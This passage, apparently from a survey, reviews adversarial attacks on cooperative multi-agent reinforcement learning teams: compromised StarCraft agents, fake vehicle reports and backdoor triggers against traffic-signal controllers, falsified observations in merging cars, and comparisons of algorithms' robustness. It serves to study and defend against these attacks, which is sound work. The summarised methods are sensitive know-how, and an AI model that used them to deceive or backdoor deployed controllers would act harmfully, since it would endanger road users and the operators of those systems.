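The share of the team that was compromised predicted the damage better than the number of compromised agents did, as one would expect of agents that respond to an average. In the battle, under random selection, a team of 64 with 16 compromised agents earned 1.5 points per member, while a team of 144 with 18 compromised earned 5.1. The two teams were much closer at equal shares, earning 4.7 and 5.1 points per member with an eighth of the agents compromised, and 1.5 and 1.7 with a quarter. (These figures assume that the reported reward is a total for the team.) The flocks were also close at equal shares, with attack scores of −2.3 and −2.2 per member when a fifth of them were compromised. Share no longer predicted the result in the battle when half the agents were compromised, as the larger team then did far worse per member.

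In StarCraft, too, a single compromised agent does less damage as the team grows. Hu and Zhang's attacker needed only one Marine to defeat a team of eight, but one was not enough in a team of 25. Even against AdapAM, the team of 27 won 28% of its games.

The share of agents attacked predicts the damage less well here than in the battle. A team of 25 Marines with five under attack held up better than a team of eight with one under attack, even though five of 25 is a larger share. This may be partly because attackers that target more agents are harder to train. On 8m, Hu and Zhang's attacker did worse with two Marines than with one, although it could have left the second alone. It also changed fewer actions with two, so the penalty for interfering may have made it interfere too little.

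Neither measure allows for differences between units as large as the one between the Colossus and a Zealot.

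## Traffic signals and connected vehicles

In a network of traffic lights, one junction can harm the others without misleading their controllers. If it holds cars back for too long, the queue grows until it blocks the junction behind it. Experiments therefore need to distinguish bad decisions that spread between controllers from queues that spread along the road, but few do. In most experiments, the attacker is an outsider who sends false data to the signals, not a member of the team. All the attacks on learned controllers took place in simulators.

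### From queue lengths to green lights

The controller in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* runs a single junction, modelled on a real one in Cologne. For each of eight lanes it receives the number of queued vehicles and the time the first of them has waited, 16 numbers in all. Every ten seconds it picks one of eight phases, which are sets of movements that can have a green light together without conflict. A change of phase uses up three of the ten seconds on yellow. The reward is

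$$r_t = \frac{W_{t-1} - W_t}{200} + \frac{L_{t-1} - L_t}{40},$$

where $W$ is the total waiting time in seconds of the first vehicles in all the queues, and $L$ is the total number of queued vehicles. If one decision cuts $W$ from 120 to 80 seconds and $L$ from 14 to 10 vehicles, the controller earns 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. After training with PPO, it kept the average wait at 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds for lights on a fixed timetable.

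Several such junctions can form a cooperative team. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), each of the nine junctions on a three-by-three grid has one agent, and all the agents share a policy. Each agent receives 64 numbers about nearby traffic and 15 about the signals at its own junction and the four around it. For each of these junctions, the agent receives the current phase, the time since the last change and whether the lights are between phases. The team reward is the sum of the nine local rewards. A misbehaving junction can therefore affect its neighbours through the traffic it sends or holds back and through the signal states they observe.

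### Vehicles that lie to get a green light

The controller may get its queue data from vehicles, which report their positions by radio to roadside equipment. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, trained groups of vehicles to send false reports that would shorten their own journeys. These vehicles are outside the team, which consists of the signals.

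Qu and colleagues' attack, CollusionVeh, doesn't use the signals' weights. One part of its network summarises the road situation and another interprets it for each vehicle, while a communication mechanism lets the vehicles coordinate what they report. They tested it on a simulation of Monaco's road network, with signals trained using MA2C, a method in which each junction has its own policy and also receives information from its neighbours.

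Vehicles that colluded saved more time than vehicles that lied independently, probably because a vehicle lying alone can get a green light that leaves another liar waiting at red. The same conflict may explain why Qu and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as the group grew.

Coordination also helps vehicles trying to cause congestion. In *Collaborative Attack Sequence Generation Model* (2024), a coordinated group increased delay by 15% compared with an attack by a single vehicle.

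### False queues on one road

*Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Zhang and Chuah, 2021) studies attacks on the signals' own networks. The attacker in the 2026 Cologne attack is much weaker and can falsify only the queue lengths on one of the junction's four roads. They can add nonexistent vehicles but can't remove real ones, and they don't change the reported waiting times. The table gives the average waiting time over eight simulated traffic patterns.

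| How the attacker chooses the false reports | Up to 10 extra vehicles per lane | Up to 20 extra vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| A random number of extra vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| With a trained copy of the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the controller. Always reporting the longest queue allowed was at least as harmful as using a copy of the controller to plan each report. Having the controller's real weights also helped little. An attacker who used the weights and could report up to ten extra vehicles per lane raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds. The wait reached 56.4 seconds only when that attacker could also alter the other roads' data and report fewer vehicles than were there.

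With ten fake vehicles, the average wait on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three roads it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The controller responded to the nonexistent queue as it should to a real one, giving the attacker's road a green light 66% of the time, up from 46% before the attack. The lights also changed less often than usual, so the extra delay did not come from time lost to yellow lights.

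This controller was more vulnerable than most. Across five others trained in the same way, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds with ten extra vehicles. Even with 20, waits under the attacked controller stayed shorter than under the fixed timetable. Waits grew by the largest proportion in light traffic. With 20% fewer vehicles on the road than usual, the larger attack multiplied the average wait by seven, compared with about three when there were 20% more.

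The junction has no teammates, so these numbers don't measure whether delay would spread to other signals. They give an idea of how badly one team member might control its own junction if someone falsified part of its input.

*Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) describes an attack that compromises the controller itself. A driver triggers the hidden behaviour by driving in a particular way, and the controller stops taking every vehicle's waiting time into account. As in BLAST, the trigger consists of ordinary actions that anyone nearby could take.

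### False data in a network of junctions

An attacker who can invent vehicles can send them to several junctions at once. Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq (2020) simulated such an attack in *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems*, using Sybil vehicles, which are false identities that one attacker controls. Here too, the attacker is an outsider who feeds false data to the signals.

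The first tests used the street plan and traffic data of central Montreal. The signals followed a fixed rule rather than a learned policy, staying green until a gap appeared in the traffic. An attack on one junction added about 23 seconds to the average trip, and an attack on three neighbouring junctions added 34.

The test with learned signals used an artificial grid of 100 junctions. Three of them shared a policy trained with PPO, and the other 97 kept the gap-based control. Al Mallah and colleagues measured the average waiting time per trip around the three junctions. It was 154.3 seconds with gap-based control everywhere. Learned control at the three junctions reduced it by 52.4 seconds, to about 102. The attack then increased it by 97.7 seconds, to about 200, which was some 45 seconds longer than with gap-based control alone.

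Al Mallah and colleagues also tested a defence in which the controller counts only a fraction of the vehicles reported on each road when it computes their average speed. The fraction is smaller for roads with more spare capacity, because an attacker could add more false vehicles there without exceeding what the road can carry. The defence improved the time lost by 48.9%, which appears to mean 48.9% of the time added by the attack. That would bring the wait down to about 152 seconds, which fits their remark that the defended signals did slightly better under attack than gap-based control did with no attack, though still worse than learned control in normal conditions. Counting half the vehicles on every road recovered only 26.5%. When there was no attack, the better defence made waiting times about 25% longer.

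The attacker reported fake vehicles to all three junctions with learned controllers, so the experiment can't show whether deceiving one would have disrupted the other two. Li, Niu and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Signal Planning for Resisting Congestion Attack in Green Transportation*. They simulated four junctions, labelled A to D, and placed a spoofed vehicle only at C.

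The attack was originally designed for a conventional planning method called COP, which predicts when each vehicle will arrive and plans the green times to minimise total delay. If a false vehicle appears to arrive just after all the others, COP keeps the light green for it, and every later phase starts late. After an hour of simulated traffic, the average delay at junction C was 156.62% higher than normal, and the attack also visibly disturbed traffic at neighbouring junction D.

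Li, Niu and colleagues then replaced COP with a team of four learned agents. Under the same attack, delay stayed about normal throughout the network. This is one of the few results in which a learned team withstands an attack on one member's data, but the attack exploits the way COP schedules late arrivals. The learned agents respond to the number of queued vehicles and the average delay, and one false vehicle should hardly change either. Nobody trained an attacker against these agents, and such training made a large difference in the earlier experiments.

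In *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed an attack on teams of traffic signals trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The attack has a limited budget and alters the signals' inputs only in states it identifies as critical. They report that it significantly reduced the signals' performance in simulation.

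Choosing those states seems to require careful tuning. When the Cologne researchers applied a rule of this kind to their junction, it selected only about 4% of the time steps, and the average wait stayed at its normal level. They note that the rule's threshold would need adjusting for each setting, so a sparse attack could still succeed.

### When a whole junction fails

Attacks on signals can spread congestion in real cities. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2006 case in Los Angeles, when two employees allegedly reprogrammed the lights at four junctions during a strike by traffic engineers. The lights stayed red too long on busy roads and green too long on quiet ones, and traffic backed up to the airport and other important junctions. These lights didn't use learned controllers. Most signals also have hardware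 that prevents dangerous combinations of green lights, so an attacker who takes one over can cause congestion but can't cause a crash by setting such a combination.

The best measurements of how problems spread between traffic signals controlled by reinforcement learning come from a study of breakdowns rather than attacks. In *MalLight*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2024) switched off the signal at one of 16 junctions in a simulated district of Hangzhou and counted how many vehicles completed their trips in an hour. They used traffic recorded in Hangzhou and artificial traffic on the same roads, which was slightly heavier and arrived at a steady rate.

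The table compares five ways of running the other signals. In IDQN, each junction learns alone and shares no information. CoLight takes neighbouring junctions into account, and Advanced-PressLight is meant to even out the queues entering and leaving each junction. Yang and colleagues designed MalLight for breakdowns.

| Control of the signals | Completed trips lost, Hangzhou traffic | Completed trips lost, artificial traffic | Fewer vehicles through the dead junction, artificial traffic | Fewer completed trips, artificial traffic |
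|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 9.2% | 19.1% | 198 | 610 |
| IDQN | 9.2% | 20.4% | 292 | 885 |
| CoLight | 8.6% | 17.7% | 243 | 813 |
| Advanced-PressLight | 7.9% | 13.8% | 204 | 678 |
| MalLight | 4.2% | 7.3% | 110 | 356 |

The last two columns show that the damage spread. With IDQN and artificial traffic, 292 fewer vehicles got through the dead junction, but 885 fewer completed their trips. Even if all 292 failed to finish, that leaves 593 lost trips unexplained. Some vehicles may have passed the dead junction too late to finish within the hour. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to queues that reached and blocked neighbouring junctions.

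In the table, lights on a fixed timetable lost about the same share of trips as the independent learners. Those lights don't react to traffic, so a neighbour's failure can't mislead them. Most of the spread therefore seems to come from the queues themselves. The robot experiments had no such comparison.

Learned neighbours can also limit the damage. MalLight tells each working junction about the traffic at the dead one and rewards it for reducing the imbalance there. If $P_i$ is the difference between the number of vehicles queuing to enter junction $i$ and the number queuing on the roads out of it, the junction's reward is

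$$r_i = -P_i - \sum_{j \in M} w_j P_j,$$

where $M$ is the set of dead junctions and $w_j$ is larger for those on which junction $i$ has more influence. A working junction may then hold cars back, at some cost to its own traffic, to keep them from joining a queue that can't move. This cut the loss of trips to about half of what Advanced-PressLight suffered. It relies on the other junctions knowing which signal has failed, which a hostile junction would presumably try to hide.

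Yang and colleagues also varied the number of failed signals in a simulated part of Manhattan with 49 junctions. MalLight's losses at the failed junctions stayed fairly flat until about 15 signals had failed, nearly a third of the network. They then rose sharply, probably because too few working neighbours remained to hold traffic back.

The exact size of the losses depends on an unusual assumption that drivers ignore vehicles already in the junction 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues added this behavior because the simulator's drivers were otherwise too orderly to cause a realistic jam at a dead signal. The resulting collisions blocked the road. With Hangzhou traffic, the simulator recorded 11 to 36 collisions at the dead junction in an hour, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that collisions are only a stand-in for the other causes of congestion.

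None of these experiments puts an attacker in control of one junction with a learned controller and measures the delay at the others. A compromised junction could do more harm than one that has stopped working, for example by releasing cars towards the neighbouring junction with the longest queue.

### One misinformed car in a merging team

When the vehicles are the learned team, false data reaches a teammate rather than an outside controller. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, trained four cars to merge from a ramp and a single-lane main road into one stream. Each car knows its own state, observes up to four neighbours (one ahead and one behind in each lane), and chooses its own acceleration. They used MADDPG, the same method used to train the robot teams that cMBA attacked.

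The simulation picks one car at random and falsifies the position and speed that car observes for one neighbour. In some tests, a learned agent chooses the size of each error to lower the cars' total reward. This makes what Shi and colleagues call a fault an observation attack on a single team member, although the attacker can't choose which one. They measured average errors of 9.1 metres in position and 3.5 metres per second in speed.

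Shi and colleagues compared an ordinary MADDPG team with one whose cars try to detect and correct false readings. Both teams trained while another learned agent injected errors. The table gives results for the best of six training runs. In the last row, the attacker trained against the fully trained team.

| Errors in one car's observations | Collisions, ordinary team | Time steps, ordinary team | Collisions, error-correcting team | Time steps, error-correcting team |
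|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 17.47 | 2.4% | 17.67 |
| Random | 19.6% | 17.49 | 10.4% | 17.73 |
| Chosen by an attacker | 21.6% | 18.36 | 10.1% | 17.97 |

The ordinary team had collisions in 13.1% of its runs even with correct observations, partly because Shi and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by varying the cars' starting speeds and setting strict rules on the distance between them. Random errors in the observations raised the collision rate by 6.5 percentage points, and the trained attacker raised it by only two more points. The presence of false data therefore affected collisions more than whether an attacker chose that data.

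The error-correcting cars were much safer to begin with, but an attacker still raised their collision rate from 2.4% to 10.1%. Shi and colleagues call the loss of performance marginal, which doesn't fit a fourfold increase in collisions. The cars' detector recognised 95.8% of the false readings in a separate test, so it isn't the obvious weak point. Correcting the readings is harder. After correction, the estimated positions were still wrong by 3.4 metres on average, which could matter when two cars are about to merge.

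An attacker can lower a team's reward without causing more crashes. Another experiment tested ordinary teams that had trained on random errors. When the attacker chose the errors instead, the average reward fell from −1.26 to −4.91, but the collision rate also fell, from 21.2% to 18.4%. The cars took about 6% longer to finish, because the attacker had learned that slowing them down also reduced the reward.

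Shi and colleagues illustrate both kinds of harm with two runs in which the attacker distorted car 4's view of car 2. In the first, car 2 seemed farther ahead and faster than it was, so car 4 left too small a gap, and the two collided two time steps later. In the second, car 2 seemed farther back and slower than it was. Car 4 braked to avoid a collision that was not going to happen, cars 1 and 3 braked in turn, and the last of them passed the merging point well behind car 2.

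In that second run, a false reading in one car changed what two cars with correct readings did. But braking when another car brakes is usually right, so cars 1 and 3 may have lost time without making a mistake. The delay spread from car to car, much as a queue spreads from junction to junction. Shi and colleagues didn't test a car that brakes for no reason. That test would show how much delay comes from blocked traffic alone.

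Other cars can also partly make up for a compromised one. In the six-vehicle road-junction task of *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the vehicles that receive false observations are members of the team. The attack allows for corrections by the other vehicles up to a limit $\alpha$, and it did the most damage with $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.06. Presumably, the attacker underestimates how well the other vehicles can respond when $\alpha$ is smaller, and plans for corrections they wouldn't make when it is larger.

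## Tests that compare training algorithms

Many of the experiments so far attacked teams that were all trained with the same algorithm. Adversarial Minority Influence, for example, was tested only on MAPPO teams, and Lee and colleagues built the defences in their 2026 comparison on QMIX by default. Such experiments can rank attacks or defences, but they can't show whether another algorithm would have produced a more robust team. MAPPO teams withstood Fang and colleagues' backdoor better than VDN and QMIX teams did, which hints that the choice of algorithm may matter.

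### Three attacks on QMIX and MAPPO

Jun Guo and colleagues compared QMIX and MAPPO in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their test framework, MARLSafe, attacks a team through its observations, actions and training rewards. They argue that a team is secure only if it withstands all three kinds of attack, because an attacker could choose any of them.

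The tests used two maps, 2s3z and 11m. The 11m map is 10m_vs_11m with an extra Marine on the learned team, so ten uncompromised Marines remain when an attacker takes over one.

The observation test is a single step of the fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and no target action.

In the action test, the attacker controls the team's first agent, a Stalker on the 2s3z map. This "traitor" learns by reinforcement learning while its teammates' policies stay frozen. It receives only its own observations and earns reward when its allies take damage or die.

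In the reward test, the attacker reverses the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training game. The table gives win rates over 32 games.

| Map | Training method | No attack | False observations | Controlled first agent | Falsified training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.25% | 0% |
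| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's text states that false observations pushed both methods below 15%, but its own results show this only for QMIX.

The controlled Stalker did about as much damage as in the original experiment by Lin and colleagues, reducing the QMIX team's reward on 2s3z to 10.07, compared with about 9.35 in the original. On 11m, the controlled Marine stayed behind the team while the others fought, then walked forward and died once they were all dead. Ten Marines can beat eleven, since teams trained with ten win more than 95% of those games, but the other ten Marines here had trained with an eleventh that fought.

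Teams trained on falsified rewards learned not to win. On the 11m map, the bonus for winning is worth about 5 of the 20 available points, so reversing it turns that gain into an equal loss. The QMIX team learned to run away, killing no enemies and losing about two Marines per game. The MAPPO team lost all eleven Marines and killed almost no enemies, though it still collected 5.89 points for damage. This attack requires access to the training process, so the results don't show how a fully trained team copes with a compromised member.

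### How many agents the observation test attacked

Later researchers have treated the observation test as an attack on the whole team. Chen and colleagues, for instance, say their rerun of the test adds noise to every agent's observations. Jun Guo and colleagues don't say how many agents they attacked. Their formula has all the agents choose their actions from the perturbed state, and they describe the whole team's behaviour as chaotic under attack, which suggests that they perturbed every agent. However, one of their sentences refers to "the attacked agent" in the singular.

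Zhou and Liu call their framework the first in which the attacked agents can vary. This implies that they read MARLSafe as attacking a fixed set of agents, but it doesn't show how large that set is. MARLSafe probably attacks every agent. If so, the 9.4% and 0% measure how QMIX performs when no agent can trust its observations, and they shouldn't be compared with results for one deceived Stalker.

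### What 32 games can establish

A team that wins no games in a short test may still be able to win. If its true chance of winning each game is $p$, it loses 32 in a row with probability

$$(1-p)^{32}.$$

If the true win rate $p$ were 0.09, the chance of winning none of 32 games would be about 5%. Zero wins in 32 games is therefore compatible with a true win rate of up to about 9%, whereas the earlier result of zero wins in 500 ruled out rates much above 0.6%.

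Jun Guo and colleagues interpret QMIX's 6.25% win rate on 11m as a sign that it copes better with a traitor than MAPPO does. The QMIX team won two of its 32 games, and the MAPPO team won none of its 32. If the teams were equally good and won two games between them, QMIX would have both wins about a quarter of the time. The MAPPO team also killed more enemies per game, 6.3 against 4.8, so the action test gives no reason to prefer either method.

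Luck in individual games can't explain the gap between MAPPO and QMIX under false observations. On 2s3z, the MAPPO team won 21 games and the QMIX team won three. On 11m, MAPPO won ten and QMIX won none. If the teams were equally good, MAPPO would get all ten wins less than once in 2,000 tries.

Luck in training is harder to rule out. The paper doesn't mention repeated training runs, and playing more games with the same trained team wouldn't show how much results vary between runs. In the Wolfpack experiments, win rates under attack on 8m had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. The 56-point gap on 2s3z is probably too large to be due to luck in training, but that is less certain for the 31-point gap on 11m.

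### Why MAPPO may have held up better

The agents' networks had the same structure under both methods, so Jun Guo and colleagues suspect that the difference arose in training. They suggest that the part used only during training, QMIX's mixing network or MAPPO's critic, might play an important role, but they ran no experiment to test this. A first step would have been to train teams without either part and attack them.

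The two methods also differ in what the agents' networks learn. QMIX estimates the value of each action assuming perfect play afterwards, so the best action may score only slightly higher than the second best. A small change in the observation can then reverse their order. MAPPO keeps raising the probability of actions that turn out well, which tends to push the scores further apart. MAPPO would then lose less performance in the observation test, but a stronger attack could still remove this difference. This explanation is also untested.

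### Robustness and resilience

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a far larger comparison. They measure a team's performance in two ways. Robustness is the expected return while a disturbance is going on:

$$J^{robust}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi, u}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

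Resilience is the expected return after the disturbance has stopped, starting from the state $s_u$ in which it left the team:

$$J^{resilience}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_{t_u} = s_u\right].$$

Here $u$ is a disturbance and $t_u$ is when it ends. Ordinary StarCraft teams under Wolfpack lost because of four disturbed time steps. They lacked resilience in this sense, since most of their losses came after the attacker had stopped.

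A team can have one without the other. In one test, two small drones flew towards their separate goals but couldn't hold their positions while an attacker distorted their observations. Once the distortion stopped, they reached their goals. Another pair coped with extra obstacles, but when it started unusually close to its goal, with nothing wrong, one drone accelerated too hard and overshot. (The appendix has the labels for these two examples the wrong way round.)

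Of the study's 18 tasks, six involve a pair of robotic hands manipulating objects, six involve drones flying in formation, three involve traffic, and three involve voltage control in power grids with 6, 22 or 38 agents. Li and colleagues call these real-world environments because they model real robots or use real data, but all the experiments took place in simulators. They left out the traffic task based on Monaco's roads because its junctions have different numbers of observations and actions.

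Six of the 13 disturbances falsify observations, using random noise, a gradient attack that looks one step ahead, or a learned attack that plans further. Each method has two versions, one that targets all the agents with a limit of 0.1 and one that targets a single agent with a limit of 0.2. Another six replace actions with random ones, the worst ones available at that moment, or ones chosen by a learned attacker, again targeting either all the agents or just one. The last disturbance changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles.

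The disturbance most like a compromised agent is the learned attacker that controls one agent's actions. The paper is inconsistent about how often this attacker is in control. According to the main text, its policy acts 20% of the time when it targets a single agent, but according to the appendix, it is in control all the time.

Li and colleagues report 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 GPU hours. The total is the product of 34 versions of the training settings, 18 tasks, five random seeds and 27 evaluations (one without a disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience).

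The study compared MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO designed for teams whose members differ. It left out QMIX because most of the tasks need continuous actions, so it can't confirm or refute the MARLSafe result.

### Which algorithm coped with which disturbance

Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the three algorithms across all disturbances combined. MAPPO and HAPPO did better under false observations, while MADDPG did better when the agents' actions were replaced.

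They attribute MADDPG's strength to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training, which gives the agents practice with teammates that don't do quite what they intended. MAPPO also explores at first, but its policies become more predictable as they improve. This explanation is plausible, though the study doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. Their explanation for MAPPO's robustness to noisy observations is weaker. They credit its central critic, but MADDPG's critics also have access to every agent's observations during training.

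Teams that performed well in normal conditions also tended to perform well under mild disturbances. This link weakened as the disturbances became more severe, so a high win rate before an attack is a poor guide to how a team will perform under a strong attack.

### Whether protection carries over

Li and colleagues conclude that it isn't safe to test a team against one kind of attack and trust the result for others. They computed how closely teams' scores under each disturbance matched their scores under every other. Scores matched more closely when both disturbances were of the same kind, such as two that falsify observations, than when one falsified observations and the other replaced actions. They also matched more closely when both disturbances had the same reach than when one affected a single agent and the other affected all of them.

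They describe disturbances of different kinds as uncorrelated, but their statistical tests only establish that the correlations are lower.

The evidence about reach is also weaker than reported. The 12 disturbances that target either one agent or all of them form 66 pairs, but the published test uses 144 correlations, apparently because it takes them from a full 12-by-12 table in which every pair appears twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the data, and the difference between one agent and all agents would no longer be statistically significant. The other test also seems to count pairs twice, but the difference between observations, actions and environment is large enough to remain significant after the correction.

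Other experiments still support the conclusion about reach. Li and colleagues report that teams trained with M3DDPG, a method that prepares them for small disturbances to every agent, fail when one agent suffers a large disturbance. In the Wolfpack experiments, training against attacks on one agent only partly protected a team against attacks on several. An owner who worries about one compromised agent therefore has to test the team with one agent compromised.

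### Training settings

In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting affected performance more than switching algorithms. Because each algorithm comes with default settings, different defaults might have reversed the result of any comparison between them.

Early stopping was the setting that helped most consistently. Robustness keeps changing after ordinary performance has levelled off, so Li and colleagues tested each team repeatedly during training and kept the version with the best combined score. On average, this raised robustness by 13.6%, and ordinary performance and resilience by less than 3% each. Some gain is guaranteed because they chose the version using the same measures they reported.

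Letting the critic learn faster than the policies also helped. MAPPO and HAPPO benefited from more exploration. Leaky ReLU, a small change to how the networks' units respond to negative inputs, helped when it was the only change but hurt slightly when combined with other settings.

Most modern implementations include GAE, which estimates how good an action was, and PopArt, which rescales rewards. Both did harm on average, but they were very useful in a separate check on Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Without GAE, the MAPPO team's reward on HalfCheetah fell from about 19,300 to 6,600.

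Sharing weights between agents also did harm on average. Li and colleagues suggest that it makes a team easier to attack because each agent expects the others to behave as it does. On the StarCraft map 3m, though, the reward fell from 18.6 to 11.6 when agents didn't share weights. People training StarCraft teams therefore can't simply follow the general advice against sharing weights, at least when their units are alike.

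With the best settings for each task, robustness rose by 35% and resilience by 60%. Here too, the settings were chosen using the same scores that were used to measure the improvement.

### Teams that trained with safety limits

A team could also learn with an explicit limit on dangerous behaviour. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong attacked teams that had trained with four methods of this kind. Each method maximises the reward subject to

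$$J^i_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right] \le c^i,$$

where $C^i$ is the safety cost of agent $i$ and $c^i$ is its limit.

MAPPO-Lag tries to keep the team's cost within a limit by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward, and the multiple grows for as long as the team exceeds the limit. HASAC-Lag uses a similar penalty with a different learning method. Before each change to a policy, MACPO calculates whether the change would break the limit. WCMASAC limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the average cost of all outcomes.

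In the main test, six agents controlled two robotic hands that turned objects over. The safety cost rose by 1 at every time step in which one particular finger bent too far. The attacker chose up to three agents at random and changed each of their readings by at most 0.06. It used the weights of the agents' networks and of the critics to find the observations most likely to lead to unsafe actions.

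| Training method | Cost, no attack | Cost, random noise on 3 agents | Cost, 3 agents attacked | Reward, no attack | Reward, 3 agents attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526 | 538 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 619 | 627 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 633 | 635 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 543 | 552 |

The safety cost rose for every team, while the reward stayed at least as high as before. The paper doesn't give the limits as numbers, so these results show that unsafe behaviour became more common, but not whether any team exceeded its limit. The clearest case is the MAPPO-Lag team, whose finger never bent too far before the attack but did so about 21 times per episode during it.

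It isn't surprising that the limits offered so little protection. They apply to the average cost during training, when the agents' observations are true. After training, nothing checks an action before the agent takes it.

Random noise raised the costs of MACPO and HASAC-Lag as much as the planned attack did. The noise also cut their rewards by 5% to 8%, which an owner might notice. MAPPO-Lag was unaffected by noise and by a gradient attack that pushed each agent's action as far as possible from the usual one. Its cost rose only when the attacker used a critic to choose the direction of the push.

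No algorithm was clearly the best by these numbers either. MAPPO-Lag had the lowest cost under attack, while HASAC-Lag had the smallest increase relative to its original cost. WCMASAC had the smallest absolute increase, at 19.1, but HASAC-Lag and MAPPO-Lag were within about two points of it, and the costs of all three varied by around 10 points between episodes. The only clear difference was that MACPO had the highest cost.

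### Whether any ranking survives

The table sets the comparisons side by side.

| Comparison | False observations | Replaced actions |
|---|---|---|
| MARLSafe | MAPPO did better than QMIX | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Not tested | MAPPO did better than VDN and QMIX |
| Li and colleagues | MAPPO and HAPPO did better than MADDPG | MADDPG did better than MAPPO and HAPPO |
| Zhu, Jiang and Kong | MAPPO-Lag had the lowest safety cost | Not tested |

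No algorithm performs best in every test, and the ranking of methods that learn action values also varies. VDN teams did worse than QMIX teams on some maps under Zhou and Liu's attack, but slightly better on average under the Wolfpack attack.

Three studies, with different tasks and different rival algorithms, give some support to a narrower claim, that MAPPO and its relatives cope better with false observations than their rivals do. An algorithm can outperform its rivals and still be unsafe, as the 31% win rate on 11m shows. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), four agents trained with PPO had to find their way across a small grid, and they succeeded only 2.5% of the time under a small observation attack. After training against such attacks, agents that still used PPO succeeded 59.2% of the time and did no worse in normal conditions. Training under attack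 made a larger difference there than the choice between QMIX and MAPPO did in either MARLSafe observation test.

Even the narrower claim fails when an attacker replaces actions, because MAPPO ranks above its rivals in one study, equal to them in another and below them in a third. None of these studies tested QMIX, MAPPO and MADDPG against the same attack after tuning all three equally well.

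## What the attackers were assumed to control and know

The attackers in these experiments had very different powers, which is one reason the rankings differ. The table gives one result for each of the main attacks. MinMax is the attack on safety-limited teams from *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

| Attack | What changes | Agents | Time steps | Needed during the attack | Needed to prepare | Damage |
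|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Observations | One fixed, of 5 | All | The agent's observations and weights | Practice games with the team, reward | 2s3z wins: 99.8% to 0% |
| cMBA | Observations | One fixed, of 4 | All | Full state, weights | Recorded movements of the whole body | Ant reward: 2,646 to 367 |
| RTCA | Observations | Two of 8, chosen at each step | All | Full state, weights | Recorded games, reward | 8m wins: 97% to 29% |
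| AdapAM | Observations | One of 8, chosen at each step | All | Full state, observations, copies of the agents | Practice games, reward, observations paired with actions | 8m wins: 100% to 0% |
| MinMax | Observations | Three of 6, at random | All | Full state, weights, critics | Nothing more | Safety cost: 0.0 to 21.4 |
| Misalign | Observations | All | All | All observations | Observations from 5,000 steps | Foraging episodes up to 189% longer at $\epsilon = 0.25$ |
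| Hadamard | Observations | All | All | Size of an observation | Nothing | Large in foraging, close to random noise in several StarCraft battles |
| AMI | Actions | One fixed, of 10 | All | The agent's own observations | Simulator with the real teammates, full state, reward | One of nine other robots led away |
| BLAST | Actions | One fixed, of 8 | 20 after the trigger | The agent's own observations | Retraining the agent, a simulator that can rewind | 8m wins: 96.8% to 4.6% |
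| Hu and Zhang | Actions | One fixed, of 8 | 5–7 of about 27 | The agent's observations | Practice games with the team, reward | 8m wins: 87.9% to 0.1–0.2% |
| Wolfpack | Actions | One of 8, then three others | 4 | Full state, the team's action values | Recorded games | 8m wins: 97.6% to 11.4% |
| Cologne fake reports | Reported queues | One road at one junction | All | Nothing | Nothing | Average wait: 5.3 to 17.5 seconds |
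| MARLSafe reward test | Training rewards | Whole team | Top 10% of rewards in each game | Not applicable | Access to training | 2s3z wins: 96.9% to 0% |

The last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because the tasks and measures differ and the damage may be greater when teammates have never trained with a failing member.

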